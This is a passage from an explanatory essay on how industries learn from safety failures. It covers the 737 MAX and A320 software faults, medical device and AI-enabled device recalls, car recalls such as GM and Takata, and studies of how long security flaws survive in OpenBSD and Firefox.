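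Boeing first designed MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, for rare high-speed maneuvers and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. During flight tests, engineers extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials responsible for certification and training did not know of the change. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. When the pilots corrected with the switches on their control columns, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

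Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within a few seconds and switch off the stabilizer's electric motor. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA also agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the system, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

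The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the flight before the crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew find the right switches. The crew's maintenance log entry left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. The crew on that flight countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

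Boeing and the FAA understood the hazard within days. On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a stabilizer that moves by itself, but the order did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later. In December the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

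Investigators have disagreed about how much other failures contributed to the crashes. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, including faulty repair of the sensor and poor coordination in the cockpit. The American accident investigators accepted that MCAS started the Ethiopian accident but complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew. These disputes matter more for assigning blame than for deciding whether to redesign MCAS, because a system that a single bad sensor can activate will eventually activate when the crew is tired or badly trained.

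Because airlines record their flights, we can estimate the MAX's failure rate. It had made roughly 500,000 flights and crashed twice by the time regulators grounded it, a rate of about four fatal accidents per million flights. That is about 60 times the rate Barak gives for modern aviation, one in 16 million. Because there were only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per million, but even the lowest rate in that range is eight times Barak's figure.

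Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA followed on March 13. The agency let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots and changes to wiring and warnings. These changes dealt with MCAS but could not rule out other software faults. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes a later one, which could disengage automated flight guidance during an aborted landing.

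### A good record in a different setting

AECL and Boeing both relied on experience with earlier machines that differed from the new ones in ways that mattered for safety. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing pointed regulators to the performance of MCAS on the KC-46, a military tanker, as sufficient evidence of the system's safety. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. The MAX's version had neither protection, so the tanker's record was not good evidence that it was safe.

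The Therac-20's record was misleading too, because its hardware kept a software error from hurting anyone. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that new students kept blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers on a Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. He traced the failures to unusual ways of editing the treatment settings, and then to the same programming error that had caused the deaths at Tyler. The hardware had blocked the beam every time, and without injuries nobody had looked for a dangerous fault in the software.

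A hardware backup can hide dangerous software errors. Suppose a software error would cause an overdose in one treatment in 1,000, and a hardware interlock blocks all but one in 10,000 of those overdoses. Patients would then suffer one overdose in 10 million treatments. An engineer who credits the software for this record might remove the interlock to save money, and the same software would cause 10,000 times as many overdoses. To judge the software alone, the engineer needs to know how often the interlock was triggered, which most injury records omit.

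A change in operating conditions can be as harmful as removing a backup. On its first flight, in 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software from the successful Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the space the software had set aside for it. The guidance computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. Leveson and Turner make the general point that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, "not a quality of the software itself".

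These cases do not show that reusing software is usually dangerous, because nobody investigates when reuse works. A newly written program would also have had faults. Leveson and Turner say only that rewriting software to simplify its design may be safer in many cases. A program's good record is useful evidence when the new system keeps the same safeguards and works in the same conditions, and the maker should have to show that both are true.

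### The A320 order of November 2025

Aviation can also repair a software fault quickly. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 carrying 124 people was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the federal record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, says the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was passing between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which move the surfaces that pitch and roll it.

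On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. An emergency order from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took effect the next day, according to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (EASA, 2026). Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, except that they could fly the aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the fault could put more stress on the aircraft than its structure could bear.

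About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the modification by December 1, three days after the order and 32 days after the incident, so coverage had passed 98%. By contrast, seat belts took 57 years from their invention to reach 90% use in the United States.

The comparison makes aviation look somewhat better than it should, because the A320 repair was unusually easy. Ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the fix for newer aircraft essentially reversed a recent software update and took a few hours at most, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need work, at three hours and $255 of labor each, about $140,000 in total. That figure excludes parts and cancelled flights,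 but the MAX grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

The A320 is also partly a case of a safe product becoming less safe. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor was astonished that somebody had "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how a software update could make an aircraft vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle can change a single 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. Aircraft designers have known this for decades, so they have several computers do the same calculation and compare the results, or they keep three copies of important data.

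Daniels, who has worked on aircraft software for nearly 45 years, suspects that the new version added a function without enough of this protection. But he calls this a guess, and the American investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026. Airbus and the regulators removed the suspect software before they were certain of the cause. They could do this easily because a trusted older version existed, whereas an earlier version of the MAX without MCAS would not have met the certification rules.

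Regulators acted faster after the A320 incident, which killed nobody, than after the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, so the seriousness of the warning can't explain the difference. They removed the hazard from the A320, but after Lion Air they let the MAX keep flying with its hazard and relied on pilots to manage it. The MAX disaster may have made Airbus and the regulators less willing to wait, though nothing in their statements proves this.

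### How one accident leads to changes at every airline

Airlines did not have to decide for themselves whether the A320 warning was serious. Independent investigators, regulators who can issue binding orders, and confidential systems for reporting mistakes all help spread the lessons of an accident.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, investigators work to prevent accidents and do not assign blame. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the JetBlue investigation, with the FAA, the airline and the pilots' union as parties. French investigators brought in Airbus, EASA and Thales, which made the computers. German investigators joined later with another supplier.

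In aircraft accident investigations, the manufacturer supplies its expertise, but an independent agency can check the manufacturer's explanation. Users of the Therac-25 radiation machine had no such agency, and they learned most of what they knew about the accidents by talking to each other. American hospitals didn't have to report injuries from such machines to the manufacturer or the FDA until the law changed in 1990.

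The NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA and EASA can require them through airworthiness directives, which are legal orders to inspect, repair or modify a type of aircraft. In Europe, nobody may operate an aircraft that does not comply with an applicable directive, so owners have a strong reason to act at once. Regulators also copy each other's directives. The FAA issued its A320 order on the same day as EASA and required American operators to follow the European text, with a few exceptions.

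How much a directive improves safety depends on what it requires. The FAA's order after the Lion Air crash was also binding and came only nine days later, but it revised the pilots' instructions without changing MCAS.

Investigators see only the events that somebody reports. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction from air traffic controllers, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

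The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs.

### Do airlines learn from accidents and near misses?

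Market pressure after a crash seems too weak to explain aviation's safety record. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, 1988) found that a serious accident cut an American airline's stock market value by only about 1% on average, far less than the accident's total cost to society. It found little sign that passengers avoided the airline when the government regulated fares and routes, and only weak signs after deregulation.

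*Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, tested whether airlines improve after accidents, using data on American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes later had fewer accidents than those whose problems were all alike. The paper suggests that when causes vary, people have to search more deeply and can't simply blame the pilot. This benefit appeared mainly at airlines with specialized operations. Airlines with more diverse operations seemed to learn from other companies' experience and from general advances in technology.

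In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley also studied near misses. Using American data from 1990 to 2007, they compared each airline with itself over time to see whether its accidents became less frequent after various kinds of events. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger.

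Part of the improvement after an airline's own accidents could be chance, because a more normal period tends to follow an unusually bad one even if nobody changes anything. Chance can't explain why airlines improve after other companies' accidents, but new rules for all airlines might. Neither study can separate what airlines learned voluntarily from what regulators made them do.

The result on near misses fits the accidents well. Blown fuses in Chicago and error messages at Tyler looked like nuisances, and staff treated them that way. The Lion Air crew that survived had a much more alarming flight, but the next crew never received important details about it.

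Even a well-monitored system can record many near misses without anyone acting on them. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined records of flights near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 cases in which a helicopter and a commercial airplane came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Data showing the danger had been available for years, but nobody had acted on it.

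Fixing the airspace has also taken longer than fixing the A320. According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), a committee found that safety gaps remained in the airspace around the airport 21 months after the collision, including an unresolved conflict over altitude requirements for its routes. Reverting to an older version of a program takes a few hours and affects one type of aircraft, but redesigning shared airspace requires agreement among agencies with different priorities, which an airworthiness directive cannot impose.

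## Recall and injury records for medical devices and cars

Owners of recalled medical devices and cars are under much less pressure to act than airlines that receive an airworthiness directive. A hospital may not know which wards have its recalled pumps, and American drivers can usually ignore a recall letter indefinitely. Many dangerous units can therefore stay in use after a recall.

### How recalls and injury reports arise

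A recall can remove a product from the market or correct it in place, as when a company fixes a pump's software and leaves the pump at the bedside. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a review by the US Congress's auditors, counted 3,934 recalls of medical devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. About 9% were Class I, the most serious kind, in which using the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

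Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of these recalls. The FDA has ordered only four recalls since it gained the power to do so in 1990, and none since 1992. We can't tell from these figures how many manufacturers would have acted without outside pressure, because they know that the FDA can order a recall and that injured patients can sue.

Manufacturers send more than 95% of adverse event reports for medical devices, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event after learning of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports, of which 71% arrived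 on time and 9% arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Some events never reach the FDA. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a maker of warming blankets hadn't reported cases in which the blankets burned patients.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of reports has grown quickly. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports for all devices from 2015 to 2019, or about a million a year. FDA officials told GAO they now receive 2 to 4 million a year.

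The number of reported injuries equals the number of uses times the injury rate per use times the share of injuries reported. Suppose doctors use a device a million times a year, it injures one patient in every 10,000 uses, and hospitals report 10% of injuries to the FDA. The device injures 100 patients a year, and the FDA receives 10 reports. Some years later, use has doubled, the injury rate has halved, and hospitals report 50% of injuries. The device still injures 100 patients a year, but the FDA now receives 50 reports, even though the device is twice as safe per use.

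Most reports don't describe an injury. About 65% of those in the BMJ study concerned malfunctions, and 0.3% concerned deaths. Malfunctions can be as minor as a cracked case, so the total number of reports is a poor measure of harm.

A recall's status doesn't reliably show whether the devices have been fixed. GAO found that 62% of the recalls from 2020 to 2024 were still open, but an open recall may only be waiting for paperwork. After a manufacturer said it had finished a Class I recall, the FDA took an average of 263 working days, about a year, to close the case. A recall can also be closed with some units unfixed, because the manufacturer only has to recover or correct those it could reasonably be expected to reach. FDA staff told GAO that they often lack time to read progress reports or check in person that hospitals have acted, so the share of units recovered or corrected is often uncertain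 even after a case closes.

The remedy may also be too weak. In 2022 the FDA warned hospitals about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway, and the manufacturer responded with new advice on what to do if this happened. In July 2024 the manufacturer told hospitals to stop using the tubes, having by then received 77 complaints, some about deaths. As with the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash, the first response left the hazard in place for users to manage.

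### Clearing a device because it resembles an older one

Most medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more devices already on the market, known as predicates. It usually doesn't have to test the new device on patients. The riskiest devices, such as many implants, instead need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence.

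The 510(k) route relies on the assumption that a good record carries over to a similar product. AECL and Boeing made the same assumption and were wrong. The route also lets a manufacturer use a predicate with a bad record, including one that has had a Class I recall.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), published in the medical journal JAMA, examined 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer ones. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later as matched devices without a recalled predicate (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

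Even a sixfold increase leaves most of these devices without a serious recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimated that 510(k) devices had a 0.9% chance of a Class I recall within nine years. If that is roughly the starting risk, the risk for a device with a recalled predicate is about 6%. The JAMA study can't show that the newer devices inherited a particular fault. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators, are dangerous whenever they fail, and matching may not have removed all such differences. A regulator can still treat a recalled predicate as a warning without knowing the cause, and ask the manufacturer whether the old fault is gone.

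The effect is smaller if we also count less serious recalls. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of the 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared through this route between 2003 and 2018. Devices that cited three or more predicates with open recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than those that cited none, but fewer than 1% of devices cited that many. Recalls were slightly less common among devices whose newest predicate had been on the market longer, as we would expect if use exposes faults that designers of later devices can avoid.

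*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that 32% of devices with premarket approval had a recall within nine years, compared with 12.6% of those from the 510(k) route. This difference does not show which route is safer. It probably arises because premarket approval, the stricter process, handles the devices that can do the most damage, and doctors and regulators watch those devices closely.

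Premarket approval also misses many faults. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices that received this approval from the FDA between 2014 and 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35% had a serious recall by July 2025, half of them more than 2.6 years after approval. Yet about 72% of the recalls had causes that predated approval, most often in the design. The main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. Wider use exposed faults that testing had missed, but nearly three quarters of these devices were implants, so removing a faulty one could require another operation.

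### Infusion pumps after the FDA stepped in

Infusion pumps are a good test of learning from experience because hospitals use them widely and the FDA has tried to fix the whole product category. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counted about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009, 14 of them Class I. American healthcare facilities had more than two million pumps in 2006. The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump, and the FDA attributed many of the problems to poor design. One pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two zeros, which could multiply a dose by ten. Other pumps failed to sound an alarm, broke in routine use or caught fire.

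The FDA admitted that it had mostly dealt with failures one at a time and that the same problems kept returning. Under its 2010 initiative, the agency asked manufacturers for much more evidence before clearing a pump, including tests in the setting where people would use it. The agency also offered to check their software for programming errors.

According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, manufacturers then began submitting safety cases, which are structured arguments that connect each hazard to the design features meant to control it. The FDA inspected all 20 registered manufacturers and says the findings improved over time. In a trial with 30 submissions, it cleared more pumps and manufacturers withdrew fewer applications. These results suggest better engineering and better paperwork, but the FDA gives no figure for whether fewer patients were hurt.

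Serious recalls became more common after the initiative began. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) covers 70 recalls from 2001 to 2017. The recalls peaked in 2013, and 53% of them occurred from 2012 to 2015, or about nine a year, compared with about three a year in the FDA's count for 2005 to 2009. Stricter inspections probably explain some of the increase, since they began in November 2011 and would have exposed faults in pumps already in use.

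But the number of serious recalls hasn't fallen back since. The FDA's *TPLC*, a database that follows products after clearance, lists 90 recalls between February 2021 and March 2026 for its main category of infusion pumps. Forty-six of these were Class I, again about nine a year, even though this category is narrower than the one in the 2010 paper. Some entries are for repair companies, so one hazard may appear several times. The FDA may also classify recalls more severely than it used to. Still, if the initiative had removed the main design problems, serious recalls should have become rarer within a decade.

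The number of adverse event reports in the same database has changed far too much to measure safety.

| Year | Adverse event reports for infusion pumps |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 199,342 |
| 2022 | 888,020 |
| 2023 | 165,838 |
| 2024 | 57,730 |
| 2025 | 53,488 |

Pumps can't have become 16 times safer between 2022 and 2025. About half of the reports since 2021 mention a crack, and about half record no patient symptoms, so a large batch of reports about damaged pump casings may have caused the peak. The reports that matter most for patients are much rarer. About 6,600 mention a pump delivering too much fluid and 267 mention a cardiac arrest, though a report doesn't prove that the pump caused the arrest.

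Individual recalls give a better idea of the danger. MedTech Dive (2022) reported a Class I recall of more than 270,000 Baxter pumps that could deliver a drug at a different rate from the one shown. Baxter had received reports of 51 serious injuries and three deaths over five years. Even if the true number of deaths was ten times higher, most of the pumps never killed anyone. But when a pump did deliver the wrong dose, nurses could not tell from the screen.

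Repairs can also bring back an old hazard, even at a hospital that dealt with the original recall. BD, another manufacturer, had to extend a recall to pumps that workshops may have repaired with parts from an earlier recall.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the FDA has cleared 1,357 devices that use artificial intelligence, most of them to help radiologists read scans. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, which clears a device if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed, called the predicate. A device without good clinical evidence can therefore serve as the predicate for another.

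*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Many of the devices were new, which inflates this percentage, because any recall of a device cleared in 2024 had to fall within its first year.

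Recalls are still concentrated early in Lee and colleagues' estimates that allow for the devices' different ages. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. Among devices with no recall so far, the yearly chance of a first one therefore fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% in the second and third, and 0.9% in the fourth and fifth. This decline would be expected from reliability growth, but hospitals may also watch new devices more carefully, and the study left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls.

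Clinical validation means testing a device on data from real patients. After adjusting for the device's specialty, age and type of manufacturer, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. A simpler explanation is that these companies sell more units. They made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units, and the analysis didn't adjust for how much hospitals used each device.

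A follow-up study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link with validation less certain. Of the 903 devices it covered, 43 had been recalled by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. But after adjustment for other features, missing information was associated with only a 39% higher recall rate, with an uncertainty range from 16% lower to 252% higher.

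Product type mattered much more. Devices that combined software with hardware had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software alone, and the evidence for this difference was much stronger. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing clinical information is associated with more recalls, because they set their threshold at an 80% probability that the effect was real. Their data include only 43 recalled devices, too few to rule out either a large benefit from validation or no benefit. There is a case for validation regardless of this result, because doctors need to know whether a diagnostic tool works even if it is never recalled.

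### Pacemakers and pumps that accept a stranger's commands

Recalls and injury reports are even less informative about security. In 2008, American computer scientists and a cardiologist showed that they could control an implantable defibrillator with radio equipment, because the device didn't check who was sending it commands. They read patient data, switched off treatments and made the device deliver a shock that could trigger a dangerous heart rhythm. They did this in a laboratory, from a few centimeters away, and knew of no attack on a patient.

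Four years later, *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* searched the FDA's recall and adverse event databases for security or privacy problems and found only one event with a clear connection. Attacks may have been extremely rare, but a doctor whose patient's pump stopped would have had little reason to suspect one, so the databases would have shown few attacks even if many had happened.

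Regulators began to act on vulnerabilities before anyone had used them to hurt a patient. In 2015 the FDA advised hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump because an intruder on the hospital network could have changed the dose. In 2017 it approved a patch for about 465,000 Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. It carried an estimated 0.003% risk that the pacemaker would stop working completely, or about 14 failures if every patient had accepted it. A patient who considered an attack very unlikely could reasonably refuse, so even a free patch may not reach everyone.

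In December 2022 Congress passed a law that makes cybersecurity a condition for selling new connected devices. Since March 2023, manufacturers who apply to the FDA have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide patches and list the software components in the device. These requirements came 15 years after the defibrillator demonstration, which is longer than many pacemakers last.

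The law applies to new applications, so it doesn't cover devices the FDA had already cleared unless the manufacturer changes them enough to need a new review. Hospitals often keep such equipment for a decade or more. In 2022 the security company Palo Alto Networks examined scans of more than 200,000 infusion pumps on hospital networks and found that 75% had known security gaps. The company sells products to protect such networks, and a known gap doesn't mean an attacker could easily harm a patient. But the figure covers pumps in use, and hospitals will get pumps that fall under the 2023 requirement mainly as they replace old ones.

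### The General Motors ignition switch

American carmakers also have to tell regulators about dangerous defects. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, trace this duty to a 1974 law. In 2000 Congress added an early warning system. Manufacturers send NHTSA information about possible defects, injuries and deaths under this system, but one of the worst failures to fix a known defect happened while it was running.

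General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

General Motors recorded a problem with the ignition switch in 2001, while it was still developing the Ion. In 2005 its engineers considered several remedies for stalling Cobalts and rejected them as too slow or expensive, although one internal estimate put the cost of a better part at about 90 cents per car. The company instead told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom the company hired to investigate, found that staff had classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue and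 didn't understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

In 2006 a General Motors engineer approved a stronger ignition switch for new cars but kept the old part number. Other staff later noticed that airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones. They couldn't explain the difference because the records listed the same switch for both. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took the switches apart and discovered the change. General Motors began a recall in February 2014 that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars.

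The recall began 13 years after the first internal record of the problem and nearly eight years after a working remedy was approved. The company had fixed the problem in its new cars while the old ones stayed on the road unrepaired.

NHTSA missed the defect too. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating why airbags weren't inflating in Cobalts and Ions, but the agency decided against it. The early count of deaths was also far too low. General Motors initially linked 13 deaths to the switch, but the fund it set up to compensate victims accepted claims for 124. The fund required less proof than a court would have, but it also invited claims from families, many of whom could not have known that a switch was involved.

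### Takata airbags and the cars that recalls don't reach

General Motors delayed its recall for years, but dangerous cars can also stay on the road long after a recall begins. GAO put the average share of recalled cars that get repaired in the United States at about 65% for recalls between 2000 and 2008, and NHTSA has since used a figure of about 75%. By comparison, Airbus had fixed more than 98% of the affected A320s within three days of the order. Repair rates are lower for older cars, whose owners are harder to trace and less likely to visit a dealer. American law forbids dealers to sell new cars with an unrepaired safety recall but generally allows them to sell used ones.

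The recall of Takata airbags is the largest in automotive history. The inflators contained ammonium nitrate, which can deteriorate after years of heat and humidity. The inflator may then explode in a crash and throw pieces of metal at the people in the car. These inflators became more dangerous with age, contrary to the usual model of reliability growth, so their good record in new cars was misleading.

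Honda began the first recall of Takata airbags in 2008 with about 4,000 cars. As more inflators exploded, the American recalls grew to about 67 million airbags, and NHTSA began coordinating them in 2015. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States from the explosions. Takata pleaded guilty in 2017 to deceiving carmakers with false test data. Manufacturers struggled to make enough replacement parts, and some early replacements used the same propellant, so those cars needed a second repair.

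By early 2021, carmakers had replaced about 50 million of the 67 million airbags, or roughly 75%. Owners have since had more cars repaired and scrapped others, but some of the most dangerous airbags were the hardest to replace. NHTSA estimated that the inflators in certain Hondas from 2001 to 2003 had up to a 50% chance of exploding if the airbag went off. Honda wrote to owners, called them and visited them at home, but about 8,200 of those cars still had the original part in February 2023. In 2024, Nissan warned the owners of about 84,000 older cars not to drive them until a dealer had replaced the airbag.

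Australia achieved much higher coverage. In 2018 its government made the Takata recall compulsory, set deadlines for manufacturers and published their progress. States could cancel the registration of unrepaired cars. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for more than 99% of about three million vehicles. That figure includes scrapped cars, and the Australian recall was much smaller than the American one. But the airbags and remedy were the same in both countries, and the Australian government gave manufacturers and owners much stronger reasons to complete the repairs.

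## How long security flaws survive in old software

A software maker can't patch a security flaw until somebody finds it. Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian implies that people who search old programs should keep finding previously unknown flaws. Researchers have tested this by working out when each known flaw entered a program and how long it stayed there.

### Does the supply of flaws run down?

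The dispute began in 2004, when Rescorla asked in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether finding flaws makes software measurably safer. If it does, people should find fewer flaws in a program each year as it ages. Rescorla used release dates and vulnerability records for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, each with 39 to 111 known flaws. In three of the four, the best-fitting line for the rate of discovery sloped downward, but the estimates were so uncertain that the true rate could have been constant. He also grouped flaws in a wider set of programs by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and found a significant decline in discoveries only for flaws from 1999.

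A few dozen flaws per program are too few to reveal a slow decline, so the rate of discovery may not have been constant. But errors in the data probably made a decline easier to find. People who report a flaw often check only recent versions of a program, so old flaws look newer than they are and discovery seems to fall off sooner.

Rescorla's result affects whether researchers should publish the flaws they find. When a researcher announces a flaw and the maker releases a patch, attackers also learn of the flaw and can attack any unpatched machine. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently. Suppose attacks after an announcement would cost $10 million, and an attacker who found the flaw first would do another $2 million of damage in secret. Silence costs $12 million if an attacker finds the flaw and nothing otherwise, so publishing costs less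 on average only if the chance that an attacker finds it is above 10/12, or 83%. If a program has practically unlimited flaws, two people will rarely find the same one.

The argument depends on secret attacks doing much less damage than public ones. If a spy agency could secretly use the flaw for years and do $90 million of damage, publishing would be worthwhile at any chance above 10%.

### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

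Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* answered Rescorla in 2006 with more precise dates. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They reasoned that if discoveries of security flaws weren't slowing down there, they presumably weren't slowing down in less careful projects either. But a decline in OpenBSD wouldn't prove much about other software.

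Rescorla had relied on the version numbers in a database, but Ozment and Schechter read the code. For each flaw reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they found the change that fixed it, then searched earlier versions for the one that introduced it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities they counted, 87 were already in the May 1998 release. About 61% of the code in the last version they studied had not changed since that release.

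The 87 original flaws are the best test, because programmers couldn't add to that group after 1998. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. According to a statistical model that Ozment and Schechter fitted to the data, the expected time between reports rose from about 20 days to about 42. It took 2.6 years for people to report half of the 87. The real median lifetime is longer, because this figure leaves out flaws that nobody had found by 2005 and counts from 1998 even for older flaws.

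The fall in reports could also mean fewer people were looking. If 100 people search a program for four years and then half of them stop, reports will roughly halve even if the remaining flaws are no harder to find. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this but couldn't correct for it, since vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. Their count also misses some improvements. OpenBSD's developers added protections that made many memory errors less dangerous without removing them, and the count still includes flaws that have become nearly harmless.

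In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. They collected 263 OpenBSD flaws, 114 of them discovered after the earlier study ended. This is about 20 a year until late 2005 and about 8 a year afterwards. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. If so, the improvement came mainly from removing old flaws.

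Ozment and Schechter had found no clear improvement in new code either. The code added in the first release after May 1998 had 21 reported flaws per million lines within four years, compared with about 6 for the original code. Some of the added code handled encryption, so more people probably searched it for flaws.

Firefox had almost ten times as many known flaws per line of code as OpenBSD, but Firefox's flaws lasted less time on average. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's larger community of developers and its frequent test versions helped people find flaws sooner.

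### The quiet months after a release

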